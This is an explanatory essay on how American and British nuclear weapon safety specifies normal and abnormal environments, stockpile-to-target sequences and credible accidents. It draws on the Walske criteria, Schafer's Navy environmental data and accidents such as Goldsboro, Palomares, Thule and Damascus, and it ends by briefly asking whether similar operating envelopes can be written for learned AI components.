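# Specifying normal and abnormal environments for nuclear weapon safety

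## What normal and abnormal environments are

In nuclear weapon safety, an environment is a set of physical conditions acting on a weapon, such as the jolt of a missile launch, the cold of an unheated storage building or the heat of a burning aircraft. American practice sorts these conditions into two written lists. A normal environment is an expected condition in which the weapon must stay safe and fully reliable. An abnormal environment is an accident or unusual condition in which the weapon must stay safe but need not work afterwards. Each list has a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, and the designers must show that the weapon meets it.

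The lists reflect two competing requirements. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. The requirements compete because safety devices that help prevent unintended detonation also add parts that could fail when the weapon is meant to detonate. Designers have to meet both requirements in the same weapon, so they need to know which conditions call for both and which call only for safety.

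### Why sealed weapons made accidents a design problem

Until the late 1950s, crews could keep the nuclear material out of the weapon. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which the material was kept in a removable capsule with its own storage container. The crew put the capsule into the weapon casing before use, usually in the bomb bay during flight. If the aircraft crashed before the capsule was inserted, the conventional explosive might go off, but no nuclear detonation could follow, however badly fire or impact had damaged the weapon. The conventional explosive did go off in several accidents of the period. The protection ended once the capsule was inserted, but until then safety did not depend on predicting how the weapon would behave in a fire.

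The laboratories then moved to sealed weapons, in which the nuclear material is installed at the factory and stays in place during ordinary service. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and could be ready at short notice. They also suited missiles, since no one can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. But sealing the weapons removed the separation that had prevented a nuclear detonation in most accidents. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls sealed designs "inherently operable", meaning that everything needed for a detonation is present in the weapon, even in storage, on the road or in a burning bomber.

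Safety now depended on how damage affects a weapon. Designers at first assumed that accident damage would disable the weapon's electrical circuits, but they had no technical basis for this, according to Donnell, who like Wolfgang worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which integrates the whole weapon. Later tests showed that ordinary parts behaved unpredictably in accident conditions.

Two accidents illustrate the difficulty. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from it, one of which came down under its parachute. Donnell concludes that an accident can reproduce the conditions of deliberate use, so a bomb's fall from an aircraft is not evidence that anyone meant to drop it. In December 1964 a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme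 cold to intense heat, and Wolfgang notes that the original designers had not anticipated this combination. None of the 32 accidents in the American count, including these two, caused a nuclear detonation. But the effects of accidents on weapons now had to be described as carefully as the conditions of storage and flight.

### The documents behind the two lists

For safety purposes, a nuclear detonation is a release of nuclear energy greater than the energy of four pounds of TNT. That is about two-millionths of a kiloton, the usual unit for the power of nuclear weapons, so the definition covers events far smaller than what a layman would call a nuclear explosion. Only nuclear energy counts. If a crash sets off the conventional explosive and scatters plutonium across a field, that is a serious accident but not a nuclear detonation. The government has other requirements meant to reduce the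 spread of radioactive material. The wording of the definition varies a little. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order now in force, puts the threshold at four pounds "or more" and adds that the release takes place within about a microsecond.

Two documents define the conditions for a particular weapon. The military characteristics state the armed forces' requirements for it, including those for safety. The stockpile-to-target sequence (STS) describes the weapon's storage, movement, handling and use, and the physical conditions at each stage. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), an STS may also cover moving weapons out of the stockpile for testing, modification or the replacement of parts that wear out.

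According to Donnell, both documents are still being negotiated while the weapon is being developed. The Department of Energy's 2026 order accordingly presents the numerical safety limits as the positions that its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), takes into those negotiations. A limit then becomes binding on a particular weapon through that weapon's military characteristics.

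The government classifies the STS documents for actual weapons, so outsiders can learn how the lists work and see sample entries, but cannot read a current list or check it for omissions. Most of the open literature is American, and much of it comes from the two departments and Sandia, which describe their own work.

### Where the line between normal and abnormal runs

The handbook's examples of normal conditions include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 118 to plus 68 Celsius), a force of ten times gravity at missile launch, and the shock of a container dropping up to two inches. Its examples of abnormal conditions include aircraft and vehicle accidents, lightning, shipboard fire, and a hit from a bullet or fragment.

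The American military definitions separate normal from abnormal environments by whether the weapon must still work, not by how common the environments are. The acceleration of a missile launch is a normal environment, even though no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile in war, because a warhead that failed after it would be useless. Vehicle accidents happen every day, but they count as abnormal because the armed forces do not require the weapon to work afterwards.

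The word "expected" appears throughout the definitions but doesn't reliably distinguish normal environments from abnormal ones. The Department of Defense handbook applies it to both lists. Where the handbook calls abnormal environments "expected", Wolfgang's transcription of the 1968 letter that set the limits has "unexpected" in square brackets. In both versions, the clause about reliability separates the lists.

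Rarity does come in at one point. The abnormal list holds credible accidents, meaning accidents that the people writing the specification judge plausible enough to include. An event that they consider too far-fetched appears on neither list. So how likely something is can decide whether it gets written down at all, while the need for a working weapon decides which list it goes on. (Designers have separate means of protecting against accidents that nobody listed.)

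One of the two published exceptions to the reliability test is the Department of Energy's rule for its own operations, such as assembling and dismantling weapons. The rule defines a normal environment as the one in which the department expects to do the work, and an abnormal environment as one it does not expect to occur. This makes sense for a plant, where a partly dismantled weapon does not have to function.

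The other exception is British. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *JSP 538 Regulation of the Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2014) defines a normal environment as one in which the weapon should remain safe and suitable for service. This resembles the American idea, but the British definition also includes any harmful condition with a predicted frequency above one in a thousand per year. A sufficiently frequent hazard therefore counts as normal, and the weapon must stay serviceable through it. The glossary entry doesn't specify whether the frequency is for one weapon or for all of them, which greatly affects which hazards count as normal. The regulator's *DSA03–DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) later replaced this guidance but kept its weapon safety principles unchanged, pending a review.

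### The three numerical criteria

No engineer can demonstrate "never". Both American departments concede as much in their definitions: for the Department of Defense, to "prevent" an event means to minimise the possibility of it, and the Department of Energy accepts that absolute assurance "cannot be guaranteed". Three criteria put numbers in its place. In substance, the Department of Energy order sets them as follows:

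- **Normal environments.** Until the weapon receives its enabling inputs, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a billion over the weapon's whole lifetime.
- **Abnormal environments.** Until the weapon receives its enabling inputs, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a million for each credible accident or exposure to an abnormal environment.
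- **One-point safety.** If the high explosive starts to detonate at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million, and the weapon must achieve this without the help of a safing device.

Enabling inputs are the signals and physical conditions that operate the safety devices during authorised use. Engineers call the limits for normal and abnormal environments the Walske criteria, after the official who issued them in 1968.

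The limit for normal environments covers the risk over a whole lifetime of ordinary service, while the limit for abnormal environments covers the risk once an accident has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one weapon in a thousand met a credible accident at some time in its life. A weapon that only just met the abnormal limit of one in a million would then carry an added lifetime risk of one in a billion, as much as the whole allowance for normal service. If accidents were ten times as frequent, the added risk would be ten times as large and the weapon would still comply. The abnormal limit does not restrict how often accidents happen, so keeping them rare is the responsibility of the people who store and move the weapons.

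The strict figures also stop applying once a weapon is being used. The Department of Defense manual sets the limit between a warhead's launch and its final arming signal at one in ten thousand. This is a minimum requirement, and a specific weapon may have to meet a stricter limit.

Britain's main target, set by the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator in 2014, is a frequency of unintended nuclear yield of no more than one in a hundred million per year, for all the warheads in one phase of their life cycle combined. Unlike the American figures, this one accounts for how often accidents happen. The target is not binding, and the regulator set it no lower because it thought a smaller frequency would be impracticable to demonstrate convincingly. The other British definitions are similar to the American ones. The threshold for a nuclear yield is two kilograms of TNT (about 4.4 pounds), and the single-point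 requirement is also one in a million.

### Safety, reliability and who answers for them

Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as its design or the military requirement intends. Safety, as the criteria use the term, is the prevention of a nuclear detonation in all circumstances except those the President has directed. A weapon that has burned to scrap in a fire has no reliability, but it is as safe as a weapon can be with respect to nuclear detonation.

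Engineers also approach the two aims differently: for reliability they ask what must work, and for safety they ask how things fail. For safety they prefer passive protection, which relies on material properties and needs no power or human action, because the safety requirements apply in an accident whether or not anyone intervenes. The two aims conflict somewhat, because a device that blocks energy during a fire must also let it through when the weapon's use is authorised. The handbook states that safety features compete with performance and that not every warhead type has every available feature, but that all types meet the criteria.

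The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy share the responsibility, as their secretaries reaffirmed in a 1983 memorandum. (The 2026 order uses the name "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) The Department of Defense has custody of a weapon for most of its life and sets the operational requirements. The Department of Energy, through the NNSA, designs, produces and dismantles weapons and transports them to and from the military. It also does the safety testing and analysis, and a joint group reviews the results against the requirements before the military accepts the weapon. So the department that will store and carry the weapon has a large say in describing the conditions that the other department must design it to meet. This is a useful check, but an imperfect one because the two departments bargain over the conditions and belong to the same government.

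### The design principles, and the question for learned systems

The American design approach, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), has four principles. Isolation keeps unintended energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Incompatibility makes the enabling signals unlike anything that an accident or nature would produce by chance. Inoperability ensures that in severe conditions something essential fails permanently before the isolation does. Independence means that if one safety device has a flaw, another still protects the weapon. The approach relies heavily on strong links and weak links. A strong link is a safety device built to keep blocking unintended energy in severe accidents. A weak link is a part needed for detonation that is built to fail permanently before the strong links do.

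Together, the two lists form an operating envelope, the written set of conditions for which a system's safety is claimed. Other industries write such envelopes too, and some now have to write them for systems that contain a learned component, such as software that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Engineers fit a learned component's behaviour to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. The characteristic problem with these components is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs they were trained and tested on and those they receive in use.

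Many entries in a weapon's envelope are physical quantities that an engineer can put a number on, such as a temperature, a drop height or an acceleration. Nobody has an equally short list of quantities that describes every street scene a camera might record or every sentence a person might type. It is an open question whether anyone can write an envelope for a component that takes such inputs, and then argue that the component is safe within it, as weapon designers do.

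## Describing the weapon's expected life from storage to target

To build a stockpile-to-target sequence (STS), engineers list the stages of a weapon's life, work out how people will move, store and carry it at each stage, and quantify the physical conditions. In the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Glossary of Nuclear Weapons Materiel and Related Terms*, the term means both the order of events and the document describing them. The Department of Energy's definition, *Stockpile-to-Target Sequence (STS)*, also includes "nuclear environments", presumably the radiation and blast from other nuclear explosions near the weapon's path.

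### The stages and their conditions

A weapon's life starts with assembly at a Department of Energy plant. The department's armoured trailers take it to the military, which stores it and may move it again. The military may also fit it to a missile or load it on an aircraft, where it can wait on alert. If the President orders its use, the weapon is launched or released and flies to the target. Weapons also go back for testing, modification or new parts, and the department dismantles them when they are retired.

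The nuclear documents are classified, but the US Navy has released an STS for a simpler product, the rocket motors of conventional air-launched missiles. Howard Schafer of the Naval Weapons Center in California set it out in *Environmental Criteria Determination for Air-Launched Tactical Propulsion Systems* (1968) and gave the reasoning behind each figure.

His chart has 15 columns for situations and 12 rows for conditions, which makes 180 boxes to fill. The situations are:

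- transport by truck, rail, ship and cargo aircraft;
- storage in an earth-covered magazine, in a shed and in an open dump;
- transfer between ships at sea;
- storage and handling at an airfield, and stowage and handling on an aircraft carrier;
- carriage on a jet and on a propeller aircraft;
- flight from launch to target.

The conditions are high temperature, low temperature, humidity, rain, ice and hail, snow, corrosive air, sand and dust, shock, drops, vibration and radio waves. Some of the entries look like this:

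| Situation | Hottest | Coldest | Drop | Vibration | Radio field (volts per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 120°F for 3 hours | −10°F for 36 hours | 1 foot onto dirt | 1 g | under 1 |
| Ship | 90°F for 16 hours | 40°F for 24 hours | 5 feet into the hold | 0.4 g | under 1 |
| Cargo aircraft | 110°F for 4 hours | −30°F for 4 hours | 1 foot onto concrete | 3 g | 1 to 2 |
| Earth-covered magazine | 100°F for 4 hours | 0°F for 72 hours | 1 foot onto concrete | none | under 1 |
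| Open dump | 140°F for 2 hours | −20°F for 72 hours | 2 feet onto dirt | none | under 1 |

The motor has to survive the first 14 situations but only has to work in the last one. Schafer complained that most specifications of the time ignored this difference. A motor must endure 140°F in a dump, but nobody will fire it there, so the temperature limits for firing can be narrower.

He did not chart every possible journey, because he judged that other routes through the same situations would add no new conditions. The task is manageable because planners have to foresee only the situations that make up the journeys, not every journey. The assumption is weaker where order matters. The weapons at Bunker Hill went from extreme cold straight into a fire, and separate entries for cold and fire would not describe the change from one to the other.

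Choosing which rows to include also takes judgement. Air pressure has no row because ordinary changes in the weather had never caused a rocket motor to fail. That is reasonable for a rocket motor, but some nuclear weapons have sealed cases that hold a set internal pressure, so their designers could not rely on the rocket motors' record.

### Measuring the conditions

Engineers can start with climate records, which describe the air rather than the weapon. Navy engineers measured container surfaces above 170°F in strong sun while the air stayed below 110°F. In cold weather, most ordnance never gets as cold as the air around it. Engineers therefore need to know both the surrounding conditions and how a particular object responds to them.

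For trucks, the Navy loaded a van to its weight limit, parked it in the desert and recorded temperatures over three summers. The hottest piece of ordnance reached 109°F. The team had not finished processing the data, so Schafer entered 120°F. For ships, he used seawater temperatures as a guide, because a magazine below the waterline stays close to the temperature of the water. The warmest seawater on record was 95°F, in the Persian Gulf, but the highs recorded in ammunition ships' magazines were consistently about 80°F. He chose 90°F.

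Much of the chart had weaker support. He checked the published vibration figures for cargo aircraft against a single 3,000-mile flight. He "arbitrarily" set rainfall at two inches an hour, arguing that trucks could not get through anything heavier. He called his corrosion figure, a quarter of an inch of steel lost per year, "a pure guess". Because he admitted this, a later engineer could see which numbers to replace first.

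Nuclear weapon engineers measure transport conditions too. A 2018 amendment to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency glossary added the Type 6F, a special test unit for recording transport conditions within the STS. To measure conditions during carriage on combat aircraft, engineers fit accelerometers to the components of concern and fly them over a test range.

The open equivalent of this work is MIL-STD-810, the American military standard on environmental testing. The current edition is revision H with Change 1, which Standards.ie's listing of *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* (2022) dates to May 2022. According to the scope statement in Document Center's *MIL-STD-810 Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, the standard describes how to tailor designs and tests to the equipment's actual service life and does not impose design or test levels.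 Engineers derive the tests from a life cycle profile, which lists the events the equipment will go through and the conditions it will meet in each. *JOTP-011* (2014), an American safety test procedure for munitions, recommends measuring the conditions on the actual launch platform and using a MIL-STD-810 method to turn the measurements into vibration and shock tests.

Tailoring matters because a test can be too severe as well as too mild. Schafer gives the example of a propellant that works well in a weapon that never gets hotter than 135°F. If a standard test heats the propellant to 200°F, it breaks down and the programme rejects a good design.

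### Choosing percentiles, durations and margins

A designer can't tell from a record high how often to expect it. In 1968 Schafer could not say whether a dump reached 140°F every day or once in ten years. *Quantification of the Thermal Environment for Air-Launched Weapons* (Schafer, 1978) drew on more than 50 million temperature readings. For each stage, he gave a range of three standard deviations either side of the average, which leaves out about 0.15 percent of the time at each end. The ranges were −10 to 115°F for truck and rail transport, 20 to 95°F for magazines and sheds, and −10 to 120°F for airfields. All his ranges were well within the limits of −65 and 160°F that designers had routinely used.

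Choosing a percentile means accepting some time outside the limits. If a weapon spent thirty years in one of these stages, 0.15 percent of that time would be about sixteen days. Those days need not be dangerous, since a weapon does not fail the moment it passes its design temperature. But the designer should know what happens to it then. (The percentile is also a different thing from the one-in-a-billion limit, which concerns the chance of a detonation.)

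Schafer then weighted the extremes of each stage by the share of its life a Navy weapon spends there: 45 percent at sea, 45 percent in magazines and sheds, 5 percent at airfields and the rest in transport and dumps. The weighted average gave an upper limit of about 100°F. This is a sensible guide to long-term wear, but Schafer proposed it as a design limit, for which it seems too lenient because years in a cool magazine do not protect a weapon from 120°F heat on an airfield.

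The duration of a temperature peak matters because the temperature of a large motor lags one to three hours behind its surroundings. A two-hour peak therefore heats the skin much more than the inside. Schafer also warned of an "end point trap", in which designers show that a weapon works at its hottest and coldest limits and assume that it will work at every temperature in between. He reported that this had hurt performance at ordinary temperatures.

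The margin above the measured temperatures is mostly a matter of judgement. The truck entry is 11 degrees above the hottest truck reading to allow for unfinished data, and Schafer let project managers decide whether to add more.

### The published figures and the two-inch drop

The Department of Defense handbook illustrates normal environments with temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155°F, 10 g at missile launch and a container drop of up to two inches. These figures are examples, not limits for any named weapon. Minus 180°F is colder than any weather on the ground, so it probably reflects flight at high altitude or in space, though the handbook gives no reason for the figure. It also gives no durations or percentiles, which a designer would need.

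An object falling from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The container falls two inches, or 0.051 metres, so it lands at about 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace.

The severity of that jolt depends on the stopping distance. The average deceleration, in multiples of gravity, is the drop height divided by the stopping distance. If padding stops the weapon over 5 millimetres, it undergoes about 10 g. If it stops within 1 millimetre, it undergoes about 50 g. The padded deceleration is the same size as the launch load, but it lasts only about a hundredth of a second, while a missile's acceleration lasts much longer. A drop height is therefore of little use without a description of the container and the floor, which is why Schafer's entries specify dirt, concrete or steel.

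Two inches also assumes careful handling. Schafer thought that forklift crews normally dropped a pallet three to five inches, and he set his limit for trucks at one foot, which involves six times the energy of a two-inch drop. The handbook's figure is therefore partly a claim about the hoists and the people operating them. (Severe drops belong with the abnormal environments.)

### When the description stops matching the weapon's life

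A weapon's environment can change when the people who use it change their habits. By 1968, transfers between ships at sea had become more common because the Navy was using its carriers more like fixed air stations. According to Schafer's chart, a transfer can involve hitting steel at 15 feet per second, more than four times the speed of the two-inch drop. He also saw Marine units in Vietnam leaving missile parts in open dumps, although crews gave such parts the best available shelter when they could. Airborne alert, which kept bombers flying with nuclear weapons on board, was a similar change. New aircraft can also change the environment. When one is due to carry nuclear weapons, engineers have to check whether the radio and radar fields where the weapons will hang are within the limits in the STS.

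Ageing can make a weapon less able to withstand its environment, even when conditions stay within the written limits. Schafer reported that items with a normal storage life of three years were largely unserviceable after two in the Pacific, where salt air and biological growth damaged them. According to *JOTP-011*, explosives often become less stable with age, and heat, humidity and vibration make this worse. The United States has stopped producing new weapons and instead extends the lives of old ones, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons* explains, so the original tests have to represent longer and longer periods of service.

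Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory test weapons on shaking tables for more than 20 hours at a stretch to simulate the vibration of thousands of hours of operation. This method relies on knowing how damage builds up. Schafer had doubted that passing a short, severe test showed an item would survive a longer, milder exposure.

Conditions can also do more damage in combination. Cold makes damage from vibration and shock more likely, so a weapon that passes separate cold and vibration tests might still fail on a truck in winter. But some combinations cannot happen, so a specification should not simply put all the worst cases together. Military tests had called for 95 percent humidity at 160°F, which Schafer pointed out does not exist in nature. He tied humidity to temperature instead, allowing 95 percent at 95°F but only 45 percent at 120°F, since the air holds roughly the same amount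 of water at both points.

Twelve conditions make 66 possible pairs, even before accounting for their order and duration, so engineers have to use their knowledge of the physics to choose the combinations that matter. Under the *JOTP-011* procedure, they test some conditions together and others in sequence to find out whether the interaction or the order creates a safety hazard.

### What review and surveillance can correct

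Review works best when engineers can trace each number to its source. Kaye (2022), in *Lightning Environments for Modern Stockpile-to-Target Sequences*, argues that STS requirements should be traceable and rest on the best scientific understanding. If a limit came from one flight in the 1960s, reviewers need to know that, or they will have no reason to doubt the number and ask for new measurements. Someone also has to tell them when practice changes, such as when crews start storing weapons somewhere else, because the document will not show it.

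Surveillance of the weapons themselves can reveal ageing that the original tests missed. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency glossary describes storage monitoring, in which inspectors look for damage and may check humidity, pressure and whether certain safety features are still present. The Department of Energy also tests randomly chosen weapons from the stockpile in the laboratory. Any defect or worsening trend that could affect safety or reliability leads to a formal investigation, through which all the organisations concerned are notified. The departments can then replace parts or restrict how a weapon is used.

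If one weapon in twenty had a particular defect, though, a random sample of twenty would include at least one defective weapon only about 64 percent of the time. Most sampled weapons will also have spent their lives in ordinary storage, so their good condition is weak evidence that a weapon would withstand the hottest airfield or the roughest road in the STS.

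## Deciding which accidents are credible

Engineers can measure how rough a truck ride is on a weapon by putting instruments in the truck. They can't do the same for accidents, which are rare and seldom repeat, so someone has to judge which ones are plausible enough to specify. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver considers it impossible to plan for every scenario, although his employer, Sandia, has studied the question since the 1950s.

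If the stockpile-to-target sequence (STS) leaves out an accident, the one-in-a-million limit does not cover it, and engineers do not have to test the weapon against it.

### Where the entries come from

Past accidents are the obvious source of evidence about which accidents are credible. Sandia reviewed all the accidents to date in 1957, and by 1961 each armed service had a formal system for reporting new ones, according to *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), which Sandia wrote with the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts. But most of the record concerns aircraft, which were involved in 84 percent of the accidents, according to *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), a report to Congress. Minuteman missiles, which stand in underground silos, had one potentially serious accident in 28 years, when a small rocket fired by mistake in 1964 and a warhead fell 75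 feet. Missiles carried by submarines had none.

These figures partly reflect how the armed forces used the weapons, since bombers flew with theirs while missiles mostly stood still. To compare the dangers fairly, analysts need to know how many weapons spent how long in each situation, and the 1961 report asked the services to start collecting this information. The official count also leaves out near misses. If a fire or crash does not damage the weapon, the services class it as an "incident" rather than an accident.

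Analysts can also look for accidents that have not happened yet by going through the STS and asking what could go wrong at each stage, such as a drop from a hoist, a fuel fire on a runway or a collision on a road. In 1990 the Departments of Energy and Defense were comparing air, rail, road and water transport in this way. American nuclear weapons were then making more than a thousand vehicle trips a year and covering about a million miles. The Department of Energy flew only warheads with a less sensitive type of conventional explosive, but the Department of Defense had no such rule. For a warhead with a more sensitive explosive, a crash during air transport could therefore be a credible accident only when the Department of Defense was moving it.

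The 1961 report sorted the resulting conditions into three groups. The first is single conditions, such as fire or shock. The second is combinations of shock, crushing and fire, which severe accidents such as an aircraft crash or a missile explosion can produce. The third is outside influences, such as radio fields and stray electric currents in the ground. The report described the conditions as "not always predictable" and stated that the risk from them could never be assumed negligible.

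For any stage, analysts can then draw a fault tree. They put the event they fear at the top and work down, asking what would have to happen first. Where several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened. Where any one of several causes would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when all of them are small.

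Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew loading a missile has a serious drop once in 10,000 loadings. One drop in 100 detonates the missile's propellant, and one propellant detonation in 10 sets off the conventional explosive in a warhead. The chance of that outcome is 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in ten million per loading. If a fire during loading has a two in ten million chance of causing the same result, the total becomes three in ten million. Analysts can see from the tree which of the numbers most needs testing. A cause that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible.

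*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history of safety, security and use control, dates the arrival of fault trees to between late 1964 and mid-1966. Formal safety studies by groups of experts began earlier. The Air Force set up its study group in 1957 and 1958, and the process became permanent in 1960.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

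The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) makes the military departments responsible for assessing risk throughout the STS. They look for ways that natural events, faulty design, misuse or worn parts could lead to a breach of a safety standard. A Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group then considers their findings in judging whether the whole system, including the aircraft or missile, meets the standards. The document repeatedly refers to "credible" accidents but sets no minimum probability for one and names no official to decide which accidents qualify. That decision is therefore made during the negotiation of the STS and in the studies that follow it.

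The independence of those studies came into question in 1990, when Congress asked a three-member panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell to review the safety of the stockpile. The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), pointed out that the service that uses a weapon always chairs the weapon's safety group. Most of the members are officers of that service or civilians who report to it. The panel thought this arrangement created a conflict of interest for the members' careers, which seems right, because an officer who insists on adding an accident to the list may be imposing a delay, a cost or a loss of performance on his own service.

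The panel recommended "red teams", drawn from both departments and excluding anyone on the weapon's development team, to search for dangers that others had overlooked. If a red team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it could take it as high as the two secretaries under the panel's proposal. Stevens records that the safety studies of 1960 to 1975 already had a provision for minority opinions.

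The panel also wanted evidence that a system is safe, and would not accept a lack of evidence of danger as enough. Under this rule, a group would have to find out whether an unanalysed accident could happen before leaving it off the list.

If the group deciding which accidents are credible leaves out one that later happens, the weapon goes through conditions that no one designed or tested it for. The worst result is a nuclear detonation. A more likely one is the scattering of plutonium. The Drell panel estimated that this could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres if a typical warhead's conventional explosive detonated, and about one square kilometre if it only burned. If the group includes an accident that could never happen, the armed forces spend money, add weight or lose range for protection they don't need. Budgets show the expense of extra protection but not the risk of leaving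 out an accident, so a group under pressure has a reason to keep the list short.

### What six accidents showed about the list

When a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, its two bombs went through quite different accidents. One fell freely and broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute with little damage. Weaver reports that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that a single switch prevented a detonation. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that the switch's success was not very reassuring, because switches of the same kind had failed on other flights.

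"Aircraft crash" is therefore too broad to be a useful entry. The gentler of the two falls was more dangerous because it left the bomb in working order and resembled a deliberate release. A list that ranked accidents by violence alone would have missed this. The specification has to describe the conditions the weapon is exposed to and the order in which they occur.

At Bunker Hill, Indiana, in 1964, a fire that followed extreme cold burned parts of a B-58's weapons, although the contamination stayed close to the aircraft. The designers had not anticipated this combination, even though cold is normal in an Indiana winter and fire is common in aircraft crashes. In 1996, the Department of Defense acknowledged that credible combinations of conditions added to the risk and that their combined effects had not been tested extensively.

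In 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and both aircraft crashed. Four of the eleven crew members survived. Of the bomber's four nuclear weapons, two hit the ground and their conventional explosive went off, one came down on land without exploding, and one fell into the sea, where it stayed for 80 days. This one accident thus produced high-speed impact, explosion and long immersion in salt water. Clean-up crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States.

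According to Wolfgang, contamination from earlier accidents had never spread beyond the military base involved. The Palomares accident showed that a list of credible accidents focused on bases and their surroundings was too narrow for weapons that routinely flew over other countries.

In 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice while approaching the air base at Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its weapons. Wolfgang puts the crash 11 miles from the runway, while Weaver puts it seven miles away. Crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris over four months.

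Palomares and Thule are the only two American accidents that spread nuclear material widely, and both happened during airborne alert, which was meant to let bombers respond to an attack without delay. The laboratories had warned in a 1961 Sandia Corporation report that this and other forms of alert had greatly increased the number of situations in which something could go wrong. The limit for abnormal environments could not have helped, because it does not restrict the number of accidents. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

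The Drell panel found that no accident had scattered plutonium in the 22 years that followed. Ending the flights surely contributed, but it was not the only cause, because new weapons also had better safety features from the late 1970s.

Bombers still stood loaded on the ground. From 1974 onwards, people inside the programme warned about the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile the bombers carried. They feared a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway. The missile nevertheless stayed on alert until June 1990, after the concern had become public. In the Los Angeles Times (1990), the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory put the odds of an accident involving these missiles at much less than one in 100. This estimate covered accidents rather than detonations, so it is consistent with the one-in-a-million limit, but it suggests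 that the accident belonged on the list of credible accidents. The departments knew the accident was plausible and still left the weapon exposed to it for sixteen years.

In 1980, a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about seventy feet, bounced and struck the Titan II missile, which began to leak fuel. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person and seriously injuring others. Searchers recovered the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination.

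The 1961 report had already included a missile explosion among the severe accidents that designers should consider. That entry would cover an explosion from any cause, so nobody needed to list a dropped socket, which no one could reasonably have been expected to do. A list of conditions at the weapon can remain valid even if nobody has imagined how those conditions would arise. The cause still mattered a great deal to the people in the silo, since better tools and procedures could have prevented the accident altogether.

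In 2008, a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming to investigate a faulty sensor reading. They found that a fire had burned through the sensor's wires five days earlier, unnoticed. According to Weaver, the fire arose from a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition, and large amounts of duct tape on the missile's cables. The warhead and most of the missile were undamaged.

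Each of these problems was minor and easy to dismiss on its own, so a stage-by-stage review could have noted them all without anyone identifying the fire as a possible result. The delay in finding the fire is more troubling for anyone who relies on the accident record. If the flames had missed the sensor wires, the crew would have had no reason to visit that day, and the record might have shown another uneventful week. A hazard's absence from the record is therefore reassuring only where people would have noticed the hazard if it had occurred.

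### The dispute over Trident

The best-documented argument about credibility concerned the Trident II missile carried by American submarines. In 1990 the Navy moved these missiles and loaded them into submarines with the warheads already attached. The warheads sit close to the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate as well as burn. The Drell panel worried that a handling accident might detonate the propellant, which might then set off the conventional explosive in the warheads. That could release plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear detonation above the four-pound threshold.

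The people who chose the design in 1983 had considered a less sensitive explosive for the warheads but judged its safety advantage to be minor "to the point of insignificance", because submarine missiles spend their time at sea or at isolated bases. The Navy would also have had to accept slightly less powerful warheads, about a tenth less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

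The 1983 judgement thus combined two claims, that an accident was unlikely and that few people would be nearby if it happened. The panel thought neither had enough support. Computers had only recently become fast enough to simulate such accidents in three dimensions, and the new results showed that the older two-dimensional calculations could be misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously believed. The panel asked for measurements of how an accident would affect the propellant and how the propellant would then affect the warhead. It did not claim that the accident was likely, and it left open whether the missile needed a redesign.

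The British government was about to bring its own Trident missiles into service. In Hansard (1991), the Earl of Arran told the House of Lords that officials and independent advisers had studied the report and that ministers remained completely satisfied with Trident's safety. He added that all three panel members had testified that the American stockpile was safe, which was a fair correction to some of the alarm. Otherwise, he relied on Britain's good safety record and on safety trials still to come. That record came from older missiles, so it was little evidence of whether a new one could survive a loading accident.

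Kidder agreed with much of the panel's reasoning but thought it had not gone far enough, because the same concern applied to the older Trident I missile, which the Navy had deployed in far larger numbers and the panel had largely overlooked. He also reported that, since the panel's report, crews had begun attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, so an explosion during loading could no longer reach them. The panel had pointed out that this change would remove the concern.

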